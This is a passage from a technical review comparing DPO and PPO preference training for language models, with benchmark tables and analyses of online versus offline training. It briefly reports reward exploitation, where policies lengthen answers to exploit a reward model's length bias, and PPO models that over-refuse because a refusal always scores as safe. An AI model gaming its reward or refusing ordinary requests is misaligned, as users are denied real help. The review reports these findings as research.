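*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) compares several explanations and finds the most support for one based on the difference between judging an answer and writing one. For many tasks judging is simpler, as with a proof that is hard to find but easy to check. A reward model only has to learn the simpler rule, which takes less data. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. DPO cannot narrow the set this way because its implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it must learn to judge and write at the same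 time. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The second row of the length example is an extreme case, in which the reward model and the policy have the same restriction and the two methods agree exactly.

Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with perfect optimisation, the better method depends on which model is too limited. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the optimum, reward-based training has the advantage because it searches for the best available policy under the true reward. The third row of the length example shows this. If the policy is flexible but the reward model is more limited, DPO has the advantage because it does not use the faulty reward scores. If both have equivalent limits, a version of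 DPO that keeps sampling new responses can beat both standard methods.

Shi and colleagues consider training with a finite number of labels. They construct a case in which the true reward depends on only a few features of the response, and reward-based training needs far fewer labels than DPO to learn a useful reward. This supports the explanation by Swamy and colleagues, but only for a case built for the purpose. We would need experiments to find out how often real preferences have such a simple structure.

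According to Wills and colleagues, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) show that a restricted policy class can prevent DPO from representing the true reward even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Wills and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that training with DPO often improves a model's ranking of preferred and rejected responses only modestly. This is some indirect evidence that a policy is hard to train as a judge, though Wills and colleagues suggest that the reference model's influence may be part of the cause.

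### Training that stops short of the optimum

Most of these arguments favour PPO, but they assume that PPO finds the best policy for its reward. The sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that PPO may not. They also ran PPO with the true reward, the score of the sentiment classifier, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect it. DPO still achieved more reward for the same KL distance. Since both methods had the same objective, PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues point to the noise in PPO's gradient estimates, which a value model can reduce only if it is accurate.

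Two runs with the same nominal β can also end at different distances from the reference model. As Lambert explains, the dataset and β determine DPO's target policy before training starts. PPO moves in steps, and some implementations adjust β during training to keep the KL distance near a set value. A comparison that reports only final win rates therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of that distance.

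## What did the direct comparisons of DPO and PPO find?

Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO have produced conflicting results. DPO performed better in 2023, PPO performed better in three comparisons from 2024, and other comparisons had no clear winner. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how well teams tuned each method, what data they gave it and where PPO's reward came from.

### The first results, from DPO's inventors

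Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with a different PPO baseline for each.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the first two to eight tokens of a film review in a positive tone. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all. They made 22 training runs across several methods, varied how strongly each run kept the model close to its starting point, and measured reward and KL distance after every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL distance. The team had improved PPO by normalising its rewards and tuning it beyond the library's defaults, so DPO's lead is unlikely to be due to a careless baseline. The main objection is that the task was easy, because a positive tone is one simple property and the labels contained no human disagreement.

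The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and Reddit posts with human preference labels. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, which was PPO's best setting. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The team had barely tuned DPO's β, so these results may underestimate DPO.

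People who compared the two models' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 judgements, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the instructions mentioned concision and 47% when they did not, so which method won depended on the wording of the instructions. The team also tested both models on news articles, a kind of text absent from the preference data. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of these articles to the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time.

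The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. The team trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset of 170,000 conversations. For the PPO baseline, they tried a model that another group had trained on the same dataset and released, but they found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the Pythia-2.8B base model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling, which generates 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, and called this "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". DPO matched or beat this proxy. The result is weak evidence about PPO, because nobody knows how a well-trained PPO model would have compared with the proxy.

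### A better-tuned PPO takes the lead

A year later, Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that PPO can surpass other alignment methods "in all cases". They compared the methods on two dialogue datasets and two programming datasets. Before the comparison, they tuned PPO's settings because a basic version had scored below SFT on one of the programming datasets.

On HH-RLHF, the team started from Llama 2 7B and scored the finished models with an OpenAssistant reward model that they had not used in training. SFT scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and the team recorded a tie if the two judgements conflicted. PPO beat DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and beat iterative DPO by 36 to 28, with 36 ties.

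The main objection is that GPT-4 judged answers to only 100 prompts. Excluding ties, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 about one time in five. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties, which makes a real advantage more likely. But the advantage may be small, because when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, PPO won 57 times and DPO 55.

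### The safety comparison and its missing labels

SafeRLHF is a dataset of over 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To combine the labels, Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They measured the results with the dataset's official evaluation models. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators had released, and a lower harmfulness score is better.

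In the main comparison with Llama 2 7B, PPO scored +1.69 for helpfulness and DPO scored −2.86. DPO's three scores exactly match those of a run in another of the paper's tables. For that run, the team had removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Helpfulness decided the label only in pairs with two safe responses, so the DPO model had learned from safety labels alone, while PPO had used all the data.

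The two runs also started from different models. The PPO model had gone through SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The DPO model had received further SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF. The paper contains enough other runs to make a fairer comparison:

| Method | Starting model | Preference pairs | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (main comparison) | Alpaca SFT | All | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
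| PPO | Alpaca and safety SFT | All | +4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO | Alpaca SFT | All | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO | Alpaca and safety SFT | All | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO | Alpaca and safety SFT | Without pairs where both are unsafe | +2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO (main comparison) | Alpaca and safety SFT | Without pairs where both are unsafe or both are safe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |

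With the same starting model and the same pairs, PPO does clearly better than DPO on all three measures. The main comparison therefore made DPO look less helpful than it was in some of its other runs, but also safer than it was on the full data.

DPO did better than PPO on all three measures once Xu and colleagues removed both kinds of matched pair from the training data. PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, its harmfulness score rose to −4.51 and its share of safe responses fell to 94.9%. They report that the PPO model often refused to answer because its reward model had learned only about safety, and a refusal is always safe. The comparison may be unfair to PPO, since its filtered runs appear to have started from the Alpaca model without the extra safety training.

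Iterative DPO is another exception to the claim that PPO wins "in all cases". With Llama 1 7B, it scored lower for harmfulness (−11.86 against PPO's −10.22), and 100% of its responses were safe, compared with 98.6% of PPO's. It also had a slightly higher share of safe responses with Llama 2. PPO was much more helpful with both models, so someone who values both safety and helpfulness might still choose PPO.

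### Code, and a score of zero

For the programming tasks, Xu and colleagues used Code Llama models and based the reward on tests. On APPS, a set of programming problems, PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label pairs. The team sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and, if none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

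The table gives pass@5 for introductory, interview and competition problems, in that order. Pass@5 is the share of problems that a model solves with at least one of five programs.

| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8% | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3% | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4% |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6% | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8% | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6% |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9% | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7% | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1% |

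PPO beat iterative DPO at every size and difficulty. At 34B, PPO more than doubled the SFT model's score on competition problems, but at 7B it did slightly worse than SFT at every difficulty, so the reinforcement learning stage did not help at that size. This does not strictly contradict the claim about "other alignment methods", since PPO and DPO both started from the SFT model, but it limits the claim's practical significance.

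The gap was widest on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. For each problem, the 34B model wrote 1,000 programs, and the team chose ten that passed the public tests and ran them on hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and standard DPO 0.0%.

The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems before DPO training and none afterward, so the training destroyed an ability the model already had. Xu and colleagues found that the trained model often wrote meaningless code. DPO need not do this badly, because a large enough β or stopping early enough would keep the model close to its starting point, with a score of about 15%.

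The training procedures also differed. The team trained PPO for 16 epochs (passes over the training prompts) and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They trained DPO for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, with β set to 0.1, although they tried several batch sizes. If they had chosen between the DPO model and its starting point by validation score, they would have kept the starting point, which scored 10.3% while the DPO model scored zero. The zero is evidence that this DPO run collapsed, so it can't be used to measure how much better PPO is at programming.

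The collapse still counts against DPO, because DPO also failed in another experiment. On APPS with a 13B model, using the pretrained model instead of the SFT model as the reference cut DPO's average pass@5 from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%. Changing β between 0.05 and 0.2 barely affected DPO's score on APPS, though that is a narrow range. Likelihood displacement could cause such failures, since correct and incorrect programs for the same problem often share much of their text, but pass rates alone cannot confirm this.

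### Five datasets under matched conditions

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods under more closely matched conditions. Both started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and used the same preference pairs. For PPO, the team trained a 13B reward model on those pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts. They tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets and tested the final models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

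They capped each dataset at 60,908 pairs. The SFT model had an average score of 56.8.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers who compared chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

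PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test), and the same test on the five differences in the table gives p ≈ 0.04. PPO's advantage in this set-up is therefore probably real, but it is negligible on two of the datasets.

Results for individual skills also differed widely from the average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The two methods scored almost the same in factual knowledge and instruction following.

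PPO's gain over DPO appears on every dataset only for coding. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower than DPO's on average. The SFT model scored 91.8 on safety, so training on Chatbot Arena made both methods much less safe, though PPO lost less. Nectar accounts for most of the reasoning gain, and PPO led by 5.4 points there. It also accounts for much of the loss in truthfulness, on which PPO trailed by 8.0 points.

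PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on maths and reasoning questions, even without examples of it in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may explain the gain in reasoning. If so, PPO may have changed how the models presented their work more than it changed their ability.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The team trained DPO models on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena's 2024 data to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Poor safety scores lowered the averages of the two Chatbot Arena models. Without those two, the scores range from 56.2 to 61.0, and that 4.8-point difference is still almost seven times PPO's average lead.

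*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of theory, cites this experiment as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The results suggest the opposite, because PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, was as large as on any other. The review also contrasts an 8% improvement from better data with 2.5% from choosing PPO. These figures are not comparable, because the 8% is a gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO in maths.

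### What a larger reward model added

PPO can use a reward model that is larger than the policy or trained on more data. Ivison and colleagues tested both options, using reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters and a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from several datasets. They evaluated each reward model directly with RewardBench, which measures how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly, and with best-of-16 sampling, in which it picks one of 16 answers from the SFT model. The table gives the best-of-16 result as the improvement in points over the SFT model. They then trained a 13B policy with each reward model.

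| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | Policy: GSM8K maths | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 | Policy: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B mixture reward model scored almost 19 points higher than the UltraFeedback one on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower on average. Only the 70B UltraFeedback reward model raised the policy's average, by just 0.6 points, mostly through better maths. A larger reward model helped more when PPO training also used prompts similar to those in the test. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70B reward model, the best policy solved 62% of the maths problems, compared with 46% for the SFT model.

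With the 70B reward model, PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grows from 1.2 to 1.8 points. The two methods no longer use equal resources, but the larger lead reflects a practical advantage of PPO, since standard DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge.

The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO scores higher in its table. Adding maths and coding prompts cut PPO's score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. A poor choice of prompts can therefore lower PPO's score by far more than its usual lead over DPO.

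### A 70B model and a third algorithm

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a much larger policy, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions well. Their dataset had only 6,766 training pairs, but at least three people had judged most of them and recorded how strongly they preferred one response. The team trained the model with three versions of DPO. Two used the strength of the preference, and the best, Scaled DPO, multiplied the loss by it. The team also trained the model with PPO and with REINFORCE, which has no value model.

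They measured the results on three benchmarks that use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. MT-Bench rates answers out of 10, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard report win rates against another model's answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Standard DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
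| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that no version of DPO beat PPO on any of the three benchmarks, though Scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO's lead of about 3 points is close to the combined standard error of roughly 2.4, so it could easily be noise. Its lead of 5.7 points on Arena Hard is less likely to be noise. These error estimates account only for the choice of test questions, and a second training run might have produced a different gap. PPO's answers were also more than a fifth longer than DPO's, which may have influenced the judge.

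The main objection is that PPO had more information. Its reward model learned first from ratings of each response's helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, and then from the preference pairs. DPO used only the pairs. Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings still had a consistent preference, so the two kinds of label contained partly different information. The comparison therefore tests PPO with an excellent reward model against DPO on a small dataset. Developers may well face that choice, but the result does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

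REINFORCE beat PPO by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.4 on Arena Hard, with the same reward model and prompts. Both gaps are several times larger than the gap between PPO and DPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in PPO's value model made its training less stable. If they are right, their PPO run did much worse than reinforcement learning could have done with that reward model, and comparing only PPO and DPO would have understated the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO.

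### A near tie in the Tülu 3 project

Two comparisons in *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the successor to Tülu 2, were less favourable to PPO. In the first, the developers used UltraFeedback to train an early SFT model that scored 55.7 on average. The score fell to 55.2 with DPO and to 54.5 or 55.5 with PPO, depending on β. The same dataset had raised Tülu 2's score on a different set of benchmarks by 4.2 points with DPO and 5.4 with PPO. The starting model can therefore determine whether either algorithm improves the score at all.

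Length-normalised DPO, which divides the log-ratio of each response by its number of tokens, was the only method that improved the early model. Its best score was 57.3 and its lowest was 46.8. But the developers tried six settings for it, two for PPO and one for standard DPO, so PPO or standard DPO might also have scored better with more attempts.

Later in the project, the developers ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a reward model on one of their DPO preference mixes and ran PPO on the prompts from the same mix. They tried several values of β and two learning-rate schedules. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's.

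The weak point of this comparison is the reward model, which the developers trained once and did not try to improve. They acknowledge that more tuning or computing power might have raised PPO's score. They chose DPO for preference training because one PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took 4 hours on one. They then used PPO for the stage with verifiable rewards.

The Tülu 3 project also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Its developers repeated the SFT stage with different random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the training examples. The average score varied by 0.3 points across five runs at 8B and by 2.6 points across three runs at 70B. These runs tested a different training stage on different benchmarks, but they suggest that leads of 0.1 or 0.3 points from single runs, such as PPO's on HH-RLHF and Nectar, are very weak evidence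 of a real difference.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares preference vectors from DPO and PPO on LLaMA-3.1-8B. It uses three random seeds, which gives some direct evidence about variation between preference training runs. A preference vector is a direction of change in a model's weights that, for example, makes the model more helpful. Researchers obtain it by training one model towards a preference and another against it, then combining the changes. The PPO vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the DPO vectors but made the model overcautious.

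The DPO vectors for helpfulness were almost identical across seeds, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions). For PPO, the similarity was only 0.257, which the paper attributes to PPO's sensitivity to noise in the reward. This variation between seeds is a reason to run PPO several times before trusting a small difference in benchmark scores, though it does not prove that PPO's scores vary as much, because models with different weights can behave alike.

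*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores across eight kinds of task, from maths to role play. PPO scored higher than DPO on SmolLM-3B (4.94 against 4.70), but DPO scored higher on Llama-3.2-3B (6.45 against 6.23) and on a third, higher-scoring model (7.39 against 7.37). On each model, at least one of the two methods changed the starting model's score by no more than 0.1 points. Results also varied by task. On the third model, PPO did better at reasoning (7.40 against 6.95) and DPO at writing (7.50 against 6.95). Because the changes are so small, the comparison is a weak test of which algorithm is better, but it does not support the idea that PPO is always better.

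### The results side by side

| Comparison | Starting model | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, GPT-J, Pythia-2.8B | DPO ahead on sentiment and summaries | Narrow tasks, and no working PPO run for dialogue |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7B | PPO ahead of standard DPO; iterative DPO sometimes safer | Only 100 prompts for GPT-4, and unequal data in the main safety comparison |
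| Xu and colleagues, code | Code Llama, 7B to 34B | PPO far ahead of both kinds of DPO | DPO made the starting model worse |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average across five datasets | Small lead, with gains in some skills and losses in others |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | PPO tied with or ahead of DPO; REINFORCE far ahead of both | PPO's reward model also learned from ratings that DPO did not see |
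| *Tulu 3* | Tülu 3 SFT models | Near tie, with DPO slightly ahead in the later comparison | Reward model not tuned |
| *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Better balance with PPO, but more caution and more variation | Tests the algorithms only as part of another method |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | SmolLM-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and a third model | No consistent winner | Little change from the starting models |

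Together, these comparisons suggest that PPO, with good tuning and a suitable reward model, often does somewhat better than standard DPO on the same preference pairs. Its lead on broad sets of benchmarks is about a point, and it can disappear when the starting model or the reward model changes. The evidence for PPO is strongest in programming, where it beat DPO in both 2024 comparisons that tested programming separately, although the largest gap came from a DPO run that had failed.

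None of the comparisons shows that PPO's update rule is responsible for its lead. Every PPO run also had a source of reward that could score new answers and trained on responses the model had just written. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, REINFORCE had both and did far better than PPO, though it uses no value model or clipping. Iterative DPO, which also trains on new responses, closed much of the gap with PPO on HH-RLHF but fell below the SFT model on both programming datasets.

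## How much of the difference comes from training on the model's own fresh outputs?

The usual comparison of DPO and PPO changes three things at once: the loss, the source of the responses (a fixed dataset or the current policy) and the source of the feedback (the dataset's labels or a reward model's scores). If PPO wins, any of these differences could be the reason.

Researchers can separate the effect of fresh outputs from the effect of the loss because the DPO loss works on any pair of responses. Online DPO samples responses from the current policy, has a reward model or another judge pick a better and a worse one, and takes a DPO step on that pair. PPO has no comparable offline version because its objective is an average over the policy's own samples. A fair test of the two losses therefore needs fresh responses for both.

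Several experiments change fewer factors at a time. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same loss to fixed and fresh responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with DPO and also compares DPO with GRPO on fresh responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varies how stale PPO's samples are. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label fresh responses during training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) keeps the responses fixed and adds a reward model.

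Two more projects show how much DPO can achieve with fixed data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained on pairs written by weak models. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent, a model that answers questions through many steps of web search.

In the grid, an arrow marks a factor that changes between the two sides of a comparison.

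| Comparison | Loss | Responses | Labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO and PPO | DPO → PPO | Fixed → fresh | Dataset → reward model |
| Tang and colleagues, offline and online | Same (IPO) | Fixed → fresh | Dataset → preference model |
| Tang and colleagues, shuffled and online | Same (IPO) | Same responses, random → original order | Same (preference model) |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Same (PPO and others) | Stale → fresh | Same (reward model) |
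| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online | Same (DPO) | From the starting model → fresh | Same (reward model or answer checker) |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, two losses | DPO → GRPO | Same (fresh) | Same (reward model or answer checker) |
| Guo and colleagues | Same (DPO or a variant) | Fixed → fresh | Collected beforehand → language model |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO and distilled DPO | Same, but with softer labels | Same (fixed) | Dataset → dataset and reward model |
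| Geng and colleagues | Same (DPO) | Fixed, with different gaps in quality | Same (the larger model's response usually wins) |
| Zhou and colleagues | SFT → DPO | Other models' → its own, but fixed | Filtered examples → language model's scores |

### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues used IPO, the variant of DPO that sets a target margin, and policies with 770 million parameters. To stand in for human judges, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which predicts which of two responses is better. They then used it to relabel four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot comparisons.

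The offline policy learned from these labels directly. For the online policy, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge fresh pairs of the policy's outputs. The golden model then measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent. Online training generally won more often at the same KL distance from the SFT model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets, with a larger lead for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning probably does not explain the lead, since the team tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. But the models were small, and the golden model's labels did not reflect how real people disagree.

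Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar test on a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a separate copy of the model to generate responses and updated it to match the trained policy every *s* steps. Training is fully online when *s* = 1, semi-online when *s* is larger, and offline when the copy is never updated.

For maths, a program compared each final answer with the known one. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one, and the team skipped problems where the responses were all right or all wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

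| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement, gaining 6.3 points compared with 11.3 on Math500 and 2.5 compared with 5.7 on NuminaMath. The AMC23 scores add little evidence because their standard errors are four to seven points. Updating the output-generating copy of the model only every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step.

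For open-ended instructions, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed each DPO pair. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results. AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
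|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The paper's table appears to have its two middle column headings swapped, because its GPT-4o figures do not match those in another table that includes the same models. With the headings corrected, online DPO's average relative improvement over offline DPO is about 58% on AlpacaEval 2 and 44% on Arena-Hard, rather than the 56.6% and 45.6% given in the text.

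Online DPO led offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, but fresh outputs may not explain the whole gap. Training used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, which is almost 50 passes over the prompts. Offline DPO would have seen the same responses on every pass, while online DPO saw new ones, so online DPO had far more distinct data. In the maths experiment, online and semi-online DPO also periodically updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept it fixed. This gave the online policies more freedom to move away from the starting model.

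Fresh responses also help a policy exploit its reward model. Athene-RM-8B gives higher scores to long answers, and answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training on instructions. To limit this, the team selected checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. The online DPO model trained only on instructions also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% accuracy on Math500.

### Why fresh responses help

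Fresh responses might help because they cover more possibilities. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run had generated and labelled, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. With the IPO loss, the new policy was generally little better than the ordinary offline policy, so coverage alone does not explain the gap between online and offline training. On the chatbot comparisons, however, the new policy came close to the online one.

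A little shuffling did not hurt performance, which fell only when the order became much more random. This fits the semi-online results, in which slightly outdated responses worked about as well as new ones.

Offline training might also do worse because fixed datasets contain poor responses. The team tested this by training a policy offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled by the golden model. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Good responses helped little when they were very different from what the policy was likely to write.

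Data close to the starting policy did help. The team built one dataset by pairing responses from the SFT model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps, and another by pairing the online policy's responses from steps 800 and 4,000. Both contained large differences in quality, but only the one with SFT responses worked well. The original data were hard to beat for the same reason, since the team had also used their responses for SFT. A fixed dataset that starts close to the policy becomes less useful as training changes what the policy is likely to write.

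How much this matters depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that trains the model to imitate the better of two responses and doesn't use the worse one. Online training still had an advantage on most datasets, but offline training on the shuffled data now matched it, so coverage may explain the gap for this loss.

A likely reason is that DPO and IPO also push down the rejected response. If the policy already gives that response almost no probability, pushing it down further does little to improve what the policy writes and can shift probability to unrelated responses. Two observations support this. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the dataset lost probability under every method, but lost the most under offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen responses did not lose much probability in online and semi-online maths runs,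 and that adding an SFT term brought no benefit.

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of up to 11 billion parameters. The gap between offline and online training shrank slowly as the policies grew, but it did not disappear. On two of three tasks, offline training on the shuffled data caught up more quickly, so coverage may matter more for large models than for small ones.

### When fresh responses make little difference

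According to Tajwar and colleagues, fresh responses are more useful when the reference model rarely writes the best responses, because training then has to change the policy a lot and new samples show how to change it further. When the reference model already writes the best responses often, a fixed dataset contains plenty of examples.

Suppose that shorter answers are better and that the reference model's answer lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens. The shorter of two random answers then averages 100 tokens, so a policy trained to imitate the shorter answer in each fixed pair also averages 100. If the policy then samples new pairs from its own outputs and trains on the shorter answers again, its average falls to 50 tokens, and another round lowers it to 25.

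Tajwar and colleagues tested this idea with PPO and rewards based on length. They always updated the policy on 64 responses at a time, but sampled between 64 and 256 at once. With larger batches, later updates used staler responses. The loss and the reward model stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of freshness better than most.

When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, training on fresher samples produced shorter answers with fewer updates. The differences grew when the preference data was also skewed away from what the reference model usually wrote. When the reward favoured answers of average length, which the reference model already produced, freshness made almost no difference. Tests with a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a more realistic preference task also favoured fresher samples, though these used REINFORCE and a weighted form of imitation instead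 of PPO.

PPO, however, worked about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, possibly because clipping limits the effect of outdated samples. Reusing samples is therefore a different problem from training on stale ones, and PPO handled reuse better than an imitation method did.

Tajwar and colleagues also examine the negative gradient, their term for updates that actively lower the probability of bad responses. PPO, REINFORCE and DPO all have it, while imitation of preferred responses does not. They found that the negative gradient and fresh sampling both help most when the reference model rarely produces good responses, and that using both helps more than using either alone. On this account, standard DPO already has one of PPO's strengths, the negative gradient, and online DPO adds the other, fresh sampling.

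### How much credit belongs to the reward model

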